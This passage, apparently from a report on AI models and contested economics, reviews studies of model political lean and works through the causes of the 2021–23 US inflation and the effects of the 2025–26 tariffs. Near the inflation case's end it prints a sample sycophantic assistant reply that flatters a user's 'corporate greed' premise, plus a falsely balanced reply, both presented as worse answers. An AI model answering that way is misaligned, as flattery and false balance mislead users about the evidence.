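The gap could have nothing to do with ideology if results that favor markets are harder to predict. To test this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each finding's difficulty from 1 to 5, then matched findings from the two sides by subject and difficulty, with 352 on each side. The average gap across all 20 models shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5. The number of models with a positive directional score rose from 15 to 18, as expected when the two sides are equal in number. GPT-5-mini may have the same blind spots as the models being tested, so this check is useful but not conclusive.

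The researchers also compared two small Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model that only continues text to act as an assistant. Tuning made both models more accurate but widened the accuracy gap from 11.5 to 16.4 points in the larger model and from 9.9 to 20.3 points in the smaller one. At least in these two models, some of the asymmetry comes from the original training text, and tuning added to it.

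### Whether the gap is political

The researchers also used models to classify which findings were contested. GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok models each predicted what an interventionist and a market-oriented economist would expect, without seeing the result, and the researchers took the majority view. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications; one accepted 94% and the other 98%. That is reassuring, but the professors were judging answers they had been shown, which is easier than producing their own. If the models oversimplify what free-market economists believe, the labels will reflect that.

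The test also treats each paper's result as the truth. Clemens and Dube studied the same California law and reached different estimates, so a test built on either paper would mark a model wrong for giving the other's answer. A model that best summarized the whole literature could lose points whenever the paper in the test was an outlier. This adds noise to every score, but it would bias the scores in one direction only if papers with one kind of result were less reliable.

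The 57.7% is a more serious problem. Suppose a model has learned 40% of the answers and picks the rest at random, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time to match the share of published results that favor intervention. It would be right in 40% + 60% × 0.577 = 75% of the cases where the published result favors intervention and 40% + 60% × 0.423 = 65% of those where it favors markets. Those figures are close to the closed models' averages. A model that had learned only 15% of the answers would score 64% and 51%, much like the open models.

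So a model with no political leaning could produce roughly the average gaps that Lee and colleagues found, just by guessing in line with the literature. The overall pattern of answers also fits this explanation. Among answers that matched either outlook, 59.5% were interventionist, less than 2 points above the interventionist share of published results.

But guessing doesn't explain the differences between models. Grok 3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were almost equally accurate on contested findings (63.4% and 63.1%), yet their gaps were 16.6 and −0.9 points. Guessing also doesn't explain why the gaps grew as the Qwen models became more accurate, since more accurate models should guess less. Some models probably lean towards intervention, though by less than the headline averages suggest.

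Even if the gap comes entirely from guessing, users will get wrong answers more often when the correct answer favors the market side. Nobody knows whether 57.7% is the right base rate for guessing. It could reflect how the economy works, or which questions economists choose to study and which results journals accept.

### How models vote on the panel's statements

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, judged models against economists' votes instead of published results. They gave 15 models from five companies 885 propositions from the Clark Center's US, European and finance panels. Each model had to answer as an expert academic economist, choose a point on the panel's five-point scale, explain its choice in a sentence or two, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. An answer counted as correct if it matched the economists' most common vote.

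Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash matched most often, at 65%, and Grok 4.1 least often, at 45%. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, matched exactly 59% of the time but was within one point on the scale 97% of the time.

The models chose "strongly agree" in 0.1% of their votes, compared with 13.1% of the economists' responses. Yet they reported higher confidence, averaging 7.47 out of 10 compared with the economists' 5.78. An assistant's mild wording is therefore a poor guide to the confidence it will report. The share of "uncertain" votes varied widely, from 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.7% for Grok 4.1.

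Models made larger errors when economists' votes were more spread out and when more economists were uncertain. Models also seemed to do worse on more recent propositions, but about three-quarters of that trend disappeared once the researchers adjusted for these two factors.

Part of this result comes from the scoring method. If 40% of economists agree with a statement, 35% are uncertain and 25% disagree, a model that answers "uncertain" is scored as wrong, though many economists would call that the sensible answer. Disagreement among economists also predicts the models' errors only weakly, since the spread of votes, the share of uncertain votes and the year together explained less than 9% of the variation in those errors.

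Gürdal and Torul measured calibration by treating a confidence of 8 out of 10 as an 80% chance of matching the economists' most common vote. On average, GPT-5.2's confidence was 6 percentage points away from its actual accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 10 points away and Grok 4.1's was 39. The economists were off by 22 points by the same measure, worse than 13 of the 15 models, but the comparison is unfair to them. Economists who say 9 out of 10 mean that they are sure of their view about the economy, not that they expect to be in the majority, and the most confident panellists often held minority views.

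Averages also hide how the models differed on the most divisive third of the propositions. On these, the confidence of Grok 4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped predict whether they were right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was almost useless. If someone asks an assistant how sure it is about a disputed cause, the usefulness of the answer may therefore depend on the model.

Checking a chatbot's answer with a second or third chatbot doesn't help much, because models agree with each other much more often than economists do. Pairs of models gave the same vote 69% of the time on average, compared with 39% for pairs of economists. On the most divisive propositions, the figures were 61% and 31%. Models from different companies agreed nearly as often as models from the same company.

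### What the models' explanations add

Because the models avoided the ends of the scale, Gürdal and Torul also tried to infer a vote from each model's written explanation. For every proposition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five sample justifications, one for each point on the scale. A second program turned all the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The researchers then measured each explanation's similarity to each of the five samples and converted the similarities into probabilities.

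By this measure, 22% of the models' explanations implied "strongly agree", though the models hardly ever chose that answer. Gürdal and Torul suggest that training makes models choose milder answers than their explanations imply.

The method may be unreliable because it magnifies tiny differences in wording. If an explanation has a similarity of 0.81 to the "strongly agree" sample and 0.80 to the "agree" sample, and is far from the other three, the formula assigns 73% to "strongly agree" and 27% to "agree". The votes it infers also match the economists' votes 28% to 38% of the time, far less often than the models' actual votes do.

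The method is also partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the samples and was one of the 15 models tested, so the method may favour Claude models, whose explanations are likely to resemble those samples. The actual votes and confidence ratings don't depend on this method and are better evidence.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

Gürdal and Torul report that models lean towards market-oriented economists, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found for most models. Gürdal and Torul compared each model's votes with those of market-oriented "freshwater" economists (defined as those at Chicago and the Hoover Institution) and "saltwater" economists (those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley). Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, matched freshwater economists 3.8 percentage points more often than it matched economists with neither affiliation, and saltwater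 economists 1.9 points more often.

The headline figure, that 13 of the 15 models had a significant freshwater bias, comes from comparing freshwater economists with unaffiliated ones. Only 10 models matched freshwater economists more often than saltwater ones, and GPT-5.2 showed no real difference. Voting style could account for some of the remaining bias. A model that never votes "strongly agree" will match an economist who votes "agree" better than one who votes "strongly agree", even though both economists are on the same side.

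The same study also contains evidence for the opposite lean. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate the reasoning of two economists, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the market-oriented John Cochrane of Hoover. On the 346 propositions where the two imitations clearly disagreed, 14 of the 15 models gave explanations closer to the imitation of Acemoglu, and only Grok 4.1 gave explanations closer to the imitation of Cochrane. This comparison again relies on text similarity, and it compares the models with Claude's impression of the two economists instead of with the economists themselves.

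The two leans could both be real at once. Suppose published studies find that a minimum wage increase reduces employment by 2%. Market-oriented economists also expect a 2% loss, interventionist economists expect none, and a model's estimate is 1.2%. The model's estimate errs towards the interventionist view relative to the studies, but it is still closer to the market-oriented economists' estimate (0.8 points away) than to the interventionists' (1.2 points away).

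The questions differ too. Many of the panel's statements are textbook economics, on which most economists give the market-oriented answer, so a model that has learned the textbook will match market-oriented economists. Lee and colleagues asked about specific findings from particular places, and kept only those on which the two outlooks predict different results.

Other research also finds that a model's measured political lean depends on the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave leading models a Swiss election questionnaire and then had them vote in 48 real Swiss referendums. On the questionnaire they agreed most with left-wing parties, but in the referendums they mostly sided with the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its referendum votes. Some models may have memorized the referendum results, since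 GPT-5.4 voted with the majority 98% of the time, which is another reason not to infer a model's lean on one test from its lean on another.

A model can give more weight to jobs than to growth and still correctly predict how a policy affects both. In *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin 2025), GPT-4o-mini rated invented economic policies from 0 to 100 after reading forecasts of their effects. Higher unemployment lowered its rating by 16 points and higher inflation by 7, while faster growth raised it by only 3. These numbers depend partly on how large a change the researcher chose for each outcome, and all the models in the study are now old. Most importantly, the prompt supplied the forecasts, so the ratings don't measure how accurately the model predicts a policy's effects.

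### Forecasting results that no model had seen

The newest models in these tests of economic lean date from early 2026. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested later ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. She used results that came out after each model's knowledge cutoff, which largely prevented the models from answering from memory. She gave them researchers' plans for 36 studies, nearly all randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the size and direction of each effect.

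On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison across outcomes such as income and school attendance. If 80% of a group have jobs, that is an error of about 2 percentage points in the employment rate. Predicting each paper's effects from the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The model's squared errors, which give large misses more weight, were about half those from always predicting no effect.

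The models were also well calibrated. Each gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time. The ranges did so 75% to 83% of the time for five of the six models, and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1, the oldest. The models gave wider ranges for results that turned out to be harder to predict.

Vivalt's results are much more encouraging than Gürdal and Torul's findings on confidence. Newer models may be one reason. Another may be that a range for a number has a definite meaning, which a confidence rating of 8 out of 10 lacks. Vivalt also used the models' highest reasoning settings, while Gürdal and Torul left optional reasoning off.

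These results support letting an assistant give its own estimate, with a range, when nobody has studied a question directly. They give weaker support for verdicts on disputes that divide political parties. An experiment with a detailed plan is probably easier to forecast than the effect of a national stimulus, which no one can randomise. An error of 2 points is also large compared with the gap between estimates in some disputes. For California's fast-food jobs, the main estimates span only 3.5%. Vivalt didn't test whether the errors leaned towards either political side.

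### A test of the direction

A better test of lean would combine the two approaches. It would use studies whose results came out after the models' cutoffs, and economists of both outlooks would say in advance what they expected. The models would forecast the size of each effect, with a range. Where several studies covered the same question, the researchers would compare the forecasts with the pooled result instead of a single paper's.

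They would then average the errors over all the contested findings, counting errors towards the interventionist expectation as positive and errors towards the market expectation as negative. Averaging over all the findings avoids a problem with the method Lee and colleagues used, which was to sort the findings by how they turned out. Sorting them that way makes any sensible guesser look biased towards the more common result.

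Using effect sizes would also make the test practical, because it would need fewer findings. If forecasting errors are about as large as Vivalt found, around 200 independent findings would be enough to detect an average lean of 0.03 standard deviations. A test of direction alone would need about 1,300 findings on each side to reliably detect a 5-point accuracy gap, and only a tenth of the findings in EconCausal are contested.

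The economists should make forecasts too. If their errors were in the same direction as the models', the likely source would be the research that the economists had read and the models were trained on, and retraining the models to be neutral wouldn't fix those errors.

Each question should also be worded as an ordinary user would ask it. Lee and colleagues, like Gürdal and Torul, told the models to answer as expert economists, and Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers change depending on who seems to be asking.

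## Worked case: what caused the inflation of 2021 to 2023

In January 2021, US consumer prices were 1.4% higher than a year earlier. By June 2022 the annual rate had reached 9.1%, according to American Action Forum's *How U.S.-Centric Is the Inflation Problem?*. Inflation measured by the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which the Federal Reserve prefers, peaked in the same month at 7.25%, a 40-year high. Inflation then fell a long way, but in early 2024 it was still above the central bank's target in most rich countries.

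Prices rose quickly elsewhere too, and inflation in the euro area peaked at about 10%. Economists at the Chicago Fed compared how much inflation had accelerated across industrialised countries and found that the United States was in the middle. Food and energy explained more of the acceleration in Europe, while durable goods had an unusually large role in the United States.

The foreign figures show that something other than US policy was pushing prices up, but they don't clear US policy of blame, as people often claim, because countries can have similar inflation for different reasons. The Chicago economists found that inflation tended to accelerate more in countries with more fiscal stimulus. Some American demand also spilled over abroad: the Federal Reserve researchers who estimated that US stimulus added 2.5 points to US inflation estimated that it added 0.5 points in Britain.

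### Shortages, energy and food

The best-known attempt to separate the causes is *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Blanchard had warned in early 2021 that Biden's relief law could overheat the labour market and set off inflation. He and Bernanke concluded that the law's critics had been right to expect inflation but largely wrong about how it would start. Their method has four steps.

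1. They write one equation each for wages, prices, and people's short-run and long-run expectations of inflation. Wages depend on expected inflation and on the number of job vacancies per unemployed worker. Prices depend on wages, energy, food and shortages, which they measure by how often Americans searched Google for the word "shortage".
2. They estimate the equations from quarterly data going back to 1990. For energy, the direct effects add up to 0.066, and past inflation feeds into current inflation with a weight of 0.335. The full effect is therefore 0.066 ÷ (1 − 0.335), or about 0.1, so a 10% rise in energy prices relative to wages eventually raises the overall price level by about 1%.
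3. Starting from the end of 2019, they feed in what actually happened to one input, such as energy, and follow its effects through all four equations.
4. They repeat this for the other inputs and add up the results. The equations are linear, so the contributions sum to the model's path for inflation.

Without any of these shocks, inflation would have stayed at around 2% or slightly higher. Shortages were the largest source of inflation in the second quarter of 2021. Energy prices explained much of the rise in late 2021 and early 2022, and much of the fall later in 2022. The labour market held inflation down at first and only gradually began to add to it.

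The car market shows how a shortage raises prices. American factories were assembling cars at a rate of 11.7 million a year in July 2020, but a lack of computer chips had cut that to under 9 million by the autumn of 2021. Buyers still wanted cars, so dealers' stocks fell to record lows and prices jumped. Ten central banks later applied the same model to their own economies, and *An Analysis of Pandemic-Era Inflation in 11 Economies* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2024) reports broadly similar results.

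Bernanke and Blanchard acknowledge an important limit of their model, which is that it takes energy prices, food prices and shortages as given and doesn't explain what caused them. If a household spent its relief cheque on a car during the chip shortage, the model counts the resulting price increase as an effect of the shortage. The two economists also found that a single common trend explained 66% of the variation in the prices of 19 commodities. Bad weather or a closed mine usually affects one commodity at a time, so they took this as a sign that strong demand, including demand from US stimulus, drove much of the early rise in energy and food prices. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then pushed commodity prices higher.

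### Splitting supply from demand

In the San Francisco Fed's *How Much Do Supply and Demand Drive Inflation?* (2022), Adam Shapiro looked for unexpected changes in price and quantity each month in more than 100 categories of spending. As in the sign-restriction technique described earlier, he treated changes in the same direction as a sign of demand and changes in opposite directions as a sign of supply. He called a category ambiguous when either change was too small to distinguish from zero.

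PCE inflation was 6.3% in the year to April 2022, up from an average of 1.5% in the decade before the pandemic. Shapiro attributed 2.5 points (52%) of the 4.8-point difference to supply and 1.4 points (29%) to demand, leaving 0.9 points (19%) ambiguous. Without food and energy, supply and demand each explained about 45% of the increase.

The method gives each category a single label per month, even when supply and demand are both affecting its price. Suppose relief cheques make more people want a car while the chip shortage cuts the number on sale. The price rises and the quantity sold falls, so the method attributes the whole price rise to supply, including the part caused by the cheques.

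Kevin Lansing, another economist at the San Francisco Fed, later used Shapiro's demand and supply series but concluded in *Is Demand or Supply More Important for Inflation?* (2025) that demand was the main driver of pandemic-era inflation, though supply's contribution was "sizable". He simulated inflation with only the demand-driven part changing, then with only the supply-driven part changing, and let each part affect people's expectations and later inflation. An assistant could therefore cite the San Francisco Fed accurately for either conclusion.

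### Relief spending

Congress passed three large relief packages: the $2.2 trillion CARES Act in March 2020, $900 billion in December 2020 and the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan in March 2021. Trump signed the first two and Biden the third. As a share of the economy, their combined headline cost was about four and a half times that of the stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis.

The estimates of 2.5 and 3 points described earlier cover the period up to early 2022. Di Giovanni, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Inflationary Impact of Fiscal Stimulus under Supply Constraints*, attribute about two-thirds of the inflation in their model between December 2019 and June 2022 to demand, and at least half of that to fiscal stimulus, which makes stimulus responsible for at least about a third of the total. Mori (2025), in *Fiscal Shocks and the Surge of Inflation*, gives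 fiscal policy the dominant role, citing the unprecedented scale of the spending.

On the other side, Ferguson and Storm argue in *Myth and Reality in the Great Inflation Debate* that it is a mistake to treat Biden's stimulus as the major cause. They point out that the spending faded quickly while inflation kept rising. This timing counts against stimulus as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out a large effect, because households can save a cheque and spend it months later.

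A more recent study supports both halves of that reply. In *Are Fiscal Transfers Inflationary?*, Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin (2026) estimate that payments to households had raised the price level by roughly 5% by the end of 2021. Spread evenly over 2020 and 2021, that would be about 2.5 points of inflation a year, which is close to the earlier estimates. The payments affected prices later than output, and their effect on prices was still significant at the end of 2024. But the study also finds that from mid-2021 supply shocks, especially disrupted supply chains, contributed most to rising prices.

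Even this figure may not cover all the relief. Governments pay out more in a recession, and Arias and colleagues count only payments beyond that usual response as a fiscal shock. Those extra payments made up about half of the unexpected surge in payments in the spring of 2020 and again in early 2021.

The same study estimates that without the extra payments, output per person would have fallen by more than 20%, a collapse comparable to the Great Depression. *Monetary Policy and the COVID-19 Inflation Shock* (2025), a St. Louis Fed working paper revised in May 2026, attributes the inflation to "large unfunded fiscal transfers". It also concludes that the payments were probably bigger than necessary but left people better off than doing nothing would have.

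### Interest rates and the labour market

The Fed kept short-term interest rates close to zero until March 2022. M2, a broad measure of the money supply, grew by 40% in the two years to February 2022. In *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique*, Sumner cites this growth to argue that the main problem was too much demand, though he doubts that fiscal policy was the reason.

Arias and colleagues find that monetary policy shocks held prices down by 2 to 4%. This seems to contradict him, but it doesn't show that low rates had no part in the inflation. A "shock" here means a departure from how the Fed normally responds to the economy. Its normal response in 2020 would have been to cut rates below zero, which it couldn't do, so the model treats rates of about zero as unusually tight. Arias and colleagues also say that monetary policy didn't react strongly enough to keep the relief payments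 from raising prices.

Whether the Fed could have prevented the inflation is a separate question. According to the St. Louis paper, the Fed raised rates too late, but acting sooner would mostly have changed when prices rose, not how much they rose in total. Using interest rates alone to smooth out the burst of inflation would have caused a deep and prolonged recession.

The tight labour market had more effect on how long inflation lasted than on how it began. In Bernanke and Blanchard's estimates, going from 1 vacancy per unemployed worker to 1.5 eventually adds about 0.64 percentage points to annual wage growth, if nothing else changes. The ratio reached 1.91 during the period. Higher wages feed into prices slowly, but unlike a jump in the price of oil, a shortage of workers keeps adding to inflation for as long as it lasts.

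### Profit margins

The evidence for the "greed" explanation is a rise in markups, the gap between what companies charge and what their products cost them. Common Dreams' *Understanding Corporate Power and Inflation* (2022), an advocates' summary of a Roosevelt Institute study, reports that markups in 2021 were the highest on record and that their increase that year was more than 2.5 times the next-largest annual increase. Companies that already had high markups raised them the most, which suggests that market power made the inflation worse.

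Inflation's other causes can raise markups. Suppose a car dealer pays the manufacturer the same as last year but has ten buyers for every car. The dealer raises the price and makes a bigger profit, but the price would not have risen without the shortage and the eager buyers. Bernanke and Blanchard suspect that this explains much of the increase in profits in some industries. They are less sure about food, because shop prices kept rising after raw commodity prices had dropped, and food retailing has become more concentrated. Higher wages and other costs could also explain why shop prices kept rising.

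Even some economists who blame corporate power don't think greed increased. In The Hill's *Corporations' thirst for profits isn't to blame for inflation, economists say*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute argues that companies had long used their power to hold down wages and now used it to raise prices. This is more plausible than a sudden increase in greed, but it still leaves open why companies changed tactics in 2021, and the obvious answer is shortages and strong demand.

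### Why the shares differ

| Study | What it explains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bernanke and Blanchard | Immediate sources of inflation, 2020 to early 2023 | Mostly energy, food and shortages; labour market small but growing |
| San Francisco Fed, 2022 | Inflation above its pre-pandemic average, year to April 2022 | Supply 52%, demand 29%, ambiguous 19% |
| San Francisco Fed, 2025 | Simulated inflation since February 2020 | Mainly demand, with a sizeable supply effect |
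| Di Giovanni and colleagues | Inflation in their model, December 2019 to June 2022 | Demand about two-thirds; stimulus at least a third |
| Mori | The recent surge | Fiscal policy dominant |
| Arias and colleagues | Unexpected rise in the price level, 2020 to 2024 | Supply chains the largest cause; relief payments about 5% by the end of 2021 |

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. Bernanke and Blanchard ask which prices rose first, while Mori asks what started the rise, so the effect of the same relief cheque can count as a shortage in one study and as fiscal policy in the other. "Demand" also includes spending by people coming out of lockdown, encouraged by low interest rates, as well as government spending. Giannone and Primiceri (2024), in *The drivers of post-pandemic inflation*, found that demand was the main driver in the euro area as well as in the United States,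 so Biden can't have caused all of the inflation attributed to demand.

Other differences are real. Supply and demand shocks made each other worse, so their shares depend partly on which is counted first, as in the earlier example of an economy with 5% inflation. Democracy's *It's Still the Post-Neoliberal Moment* cites Milton Friedman's point that a supply shock can cause sustained inflation only if fiscal or monetary policy lets people keep spending. Someone who starts from that point will blame policy for nearly all the inflation, even if every price rise began with a shortage. Read's reanalysis, described in the first section, found that weak assumptions leave supply's share almost completely undetermined, so a precise percentage always depends on stronger ones.

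The answers don't divide neatly along political lines either. The American Action Forum, a right-leaning group that accuses policymakers of "massive over-stimulus", still attributes roughly half of 2021's inflation to global supply chains.

The fall in inflation hasn't settled the argument. Supply chains recovered, relief money ran out and the Fed raised rates at about the same time, so supporters of each explanation can claim the fall as evidence.

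### What economists said when polled

The Clark Center panel voted on whether a significant factor behind US inflation was "dominant corporations in uncompetitive markets" using their market power to raise profit margins. VoxEU's *Inflation, market power, and price controls* gives the wording. The word "significant" makes this a question about the size of the effect, as "substantial" does in the rent-freeze poll.

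The Kent Clark Center's European panel considered a more careful set of statements. One repeated the claim about market power for Europe as a whole, and another limited it to "some sectors". A third attributed inflation to a mismatch between supply and demand in some sectors, whether or not they were competitive. An economist who suspected market power in supermarkets but not across the whole economy could say so.

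News reports describe economists as mostly unwilling to blame corporations. Fortune's *Greedflation* (2022) says so and cites a June 2022 University of Chicago poll in which 65% of economists opposed a law against "unconscionably excessive" prices during a market shock and 5% supported it. But the poll was about a remedy, and an economist could believe that companies had exploited the shortages and still expect a price law to make the shortages worse. An assistant therefore shouldn't cite the 65% as the share who thought greed played no part.

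### Whom the public blamed

Americans were much more willing to blame someone. Binetti, Nuzzi and Stantcheva (2024) surveyed 1,921 Americans in March and April 2024 for *People's Understanding of Inflation*. More than 75% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats blamed the government, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Americans hate inflation, full stop*, while Democrats were more likely than Republicans to blame business.

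When people had to choose the two most important causes from a list of seven, about 65% chose government spending, debt and taxes, about 40% chose production costs and only 13% chose businesses. But large corporations drew the most blame in a June 2023 survey by the research organisation NORC, which let people blame as many causes as they liked. The political science site Good Authority reports that 63% blamed large corporations "a lot" and 53% blamed federal spending. Many Americans apparently think companies behaved badly without thinking they were the main reason prices rose.

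In that survey, almost 80% of Republicans but fewer than 40% of Democrats put a lot of blame on government spending, while 75% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans blamed corporations. The two parties agreed more about foreign oil and the war in Ukraine. Only 14% of respondents said they understood the causes of the inflation very well.

Even people who blamed the same cause in Binetti and colleagues' survey often meant different things by it. Among those who blamed government spending, Republicans were more likely to point to social programmes and pandemic relief, and Democrats to tax cuts, defence and infrastructure. Among those who blamed companies, Democrats tended to say that firms had raised prices to increase profits, while Republicans tended to say that firms had expected inflation. This looks like selective attribution, though people may also have been repeating what their party's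 politicians told them.

In late October 2022, just before the midterm elections, an experiment tested the effects of such messages. Researchers randomly divided about 2,000 American adults into three groups. One group read that government spending had "skyrocketed" and that many members of their own party agreed it had caused inflation. Another read the same kind of message about corporate profits. Each message came with a graph. The third group saw no message or graph.

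The spending message made people less likely to say they would vote for a Democrat for Congress. It also lowered approval of how congressional Democrats were handling inflation and raised approval of Republicans. The corporate message had essentially no effect on voting intentions, but it weakened the belief that Republicans would handle inflation better, mainly among Republicans themselves. The spending message's effect on voting intentions seems to have come mainly from independents, though the groups were too small for much certainty.

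In the persuasion experiments described earlier, chatbots argued for a candidate or a policy. This experiment shows that a sentence or two about what caused an economic outcome can also affect how people say they will vote. The messages also claimed that the reader's own party agreed, which probably made them more persuasive than a plain causal claim. An assistant that gave only one of these explanations could still have a similar effect without mentioning an election.

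### Two answers with the same content

Suppose one user asks, "How did Biden's spending cause the inflation?" An assistant following the procedure for the California wage question could answer:

> Biden's spending was one cause, but probably not the main one on its own. Pandemic relief let people spend more while goods were scarce, and it probably added about 2.5 to 3 percentage points to inflation by early 2022. Biden's 2021 law was $1.9 trillion of the roughly $5 trillion in relief, and Trump signed the rest. Supply problems, such as the chip shortage and higher energy prices, also pushed prices up. Estimates of their share run from about a third to a little over half. The Federal Reserve was slow to cool spending by raising interest rates, and a shortage of workers later put some pressure on prices. Companies' markups reached a record in 2021, but probably mostly because goods were scarce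 and demand was strong. Relief and supply problems very likely both raised inflation, but their shares are uncertain.

Another user asks, "How did corporate greed cause the inflation?"

Companies raised their markups to a record in 2021, probably mostly because goods were scarce and demand was strong, and there's little sign that they suddenly became greedier. Supply problems, such as the chip shortage and higher energy prices, pushed prices up, and estimates of their share of inflation run from about a third to a little over half. Pandemic relief let people spend more while goods were scarce, and it probably added about 2.5 to 3 percentage points to inflation by early 2022. The Federal Reserve was slow to cool spending by raising interest rates, and a shortage of workers added some pressure later. Relief and supply problems very likely both raised inflation, but their exact shares are uncertain.

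Each answer starts with the cause the user named, states what is right about the premise and then qualifies it. After that, the answers differ only in order. Both give the same five causes with the same figures and the same confidence, so the cue test would show no difference between them.

The first answer includes who signed the relief laws because that user attributed the spending to Biden. The second user didn't mention a president, and adding one could turn a question about companies into an argument about parties. The second answer also replaces "greed" with markups.

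The figure for relief is in percentage points and the figure for supply is a share. Converting them to the same unit would make the user more likely to add them up, even though they come from studies with different periods and baselines.

The clause about interest rates cooling spending is needed because almost 60% of respondents in Binetti and colleagues' survey thought that raising rates increases inflation. Without it, many users would take the sentence about the Fed to mean the reverse. In neither answer does the assistant judge whether the relief was worth the inflation. If the user asks, the assistant can give the estimate that output would have fallen by more than 20% without the payments and let the user decide.

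### Two worse answers

A sycophantic assistant might tell the second user:

> You're right. Corporations used the pandemic as an excuse to raise prices, and that's why everything got so expensive while profits soared. In 2021 their markups hit the highest level ever recorded, and the most powerful companies raised theirs the most.

The two claims about markups come from the Roosevelt Institute study. But the answer treats a rise in markups as proof of what caused it, and leaves out relief spending, energy and the Fed. The same assistant could be just as selective with the first user, saying that Fed economists found government spending added 3 points to inflation.

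An assistant that wanted to avoid offending either of them might say:

> Economists disagree about what caused the inflation. Some blame government spending, some blame supply chains, and others blame corporate greed. It's a complex issue, and there are good arguments on all sides.

This answer would probably do well on a test of even-handedness, since both users would get the same courteous reply. It is still false balance, because it presents greed as equally well supported as two causes with much stronger evidence. It also misdescribes the disagreement, which is mostly about how much relief spending and supply problems each contributed.

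## Worked case: what the tariffs of 2025 and 2026 did to consumer prices and share prices

A tariff is a tax that a company pays to the government when it imports goods. In 2025 Donald Trump raised US tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s. An assistant can say with confidence whether this raised or lowered consumer prices, and roughly by how much. It often can't give even a rough answer about why the stock market fell on a particular day, although April 2025 was an exception.

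### The tariffs in order

The first tariff increases of 2025 came in February and March, on goods from China, Canada and Mexico. On 2 April, which he called Liberation Day, Trump announced a tariff of at least 10% on goods from nearly every country. One of the new tariffs on Chinese goods reached 125% within days and fell to 10% in mid-May. Higher rates for many other countries took effect in August. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) puts the average tariff rate at about 3% in January 2025, 16% at its peak in September and 13% in February 2026.

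Trump had based most of the broad tariffs on a 1977 emergency-powers law. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three (Popli, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). The government had to refund importers, and Trump turned to a trade law that let him impose a 10% global tariff for 150 days (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). A federal court ruled against that tariff too, but the government could keep collecting it while the case continued (ABC News, 2026, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*).

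When the 150 days ran out on 24 July, new tariffs of 10% and 12.5% on most imports replaced the temporary duties, according to Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*. They apply to 60 countries, and the administration justified them on the grounds of forced labour (Datoc, 2026, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*). In September Trump banned some Canadian products (McClelland and Wong, 2026, *TPC Tariff Tracker*). On 25 November the administration announced plans for another round of tariffs on 14 economies, including China, Japan and the European Union.

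Estimates of even the current tariff rate differ, so an assistant that quotes one should say whose it is. Yale's Budget Lab puts the rate at 11.2%, rising to 13.9% if the November plans go ahead, according to the Korean news report *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망* (정, 2026). Krugman (2026), a critic of the tariffs, puts it at about 7% in *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*. The ratings agency Fitch estimated 7.4% in July. That figure would have been 8.4% if Americans were still importing the same mix of goods as in 2024, according to BusinessToday's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4% On Latest Tariffs* (2026).

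### Who paid at the border

Trump said that foreign exporters would bear the cost of the tariffs. They can, if they cut their prices. *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?*, a New York Fed post (Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a $100 product facing a 25% tariff. If the exporter still charges $100, the American importer pays $125 and bears the whole cost. If the exporter cuts the price to $96, the duty is $24 and the importer pays $120. The importer then bears $20 of the $24 duty, or 83%, and the exporter bears the other $4.

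To estimate how much of the tariffs' cost fell on the American side, researchers compared twelve-month changes in tariffs with changes in the prices that exporters charged, for thousands of narrowly defined products from each country. The American share was 94% from January to August 2025, 92% in September and October, and 86% in November. The same method gave 100% for the tariffs of 2018 and 2019.

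The most quoted estimate, that American buyers bore 96% of the cost of the tariffs, comes from *America's Own Goal* (Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026), a brief from Germany's Kiel Institute. It uses records of about 25.6 million shipments that reached the United States by sea between January 2024 and November 2025, and compares the value per kilogram of the same product from different countries on the same day. It finds that a 10% tariff lowered exporters' prices by only about 0.4%, so exporters absorbed about 4% of the tariff. Given the margin of error, their share could be anywhere from zero to about 9%.

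They also tested this on two countries that faced sudden tariff increases in August 2025. After the tariff on many Brazilian goods reached 50%, Brazil's prices didn't fall compared with those of other countries in the Americas. For India they had exporters' customs records, which exclude shipping and insurance. Indian firms charged American buyers as much as before, relative to buyers in Europe, Canada and Australia, but the value of their sales to the United States fell by 18–24%.

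Both teams compare countries or products with one another, so they would miss an equal price cut by every seller of a product. Value per kilogram is also a crude measure of price. But the two teams used different data and got similar answers, and the Indian records make it hard to argue that exporters were quietly giving discounts.

### How much of it reached shoppers

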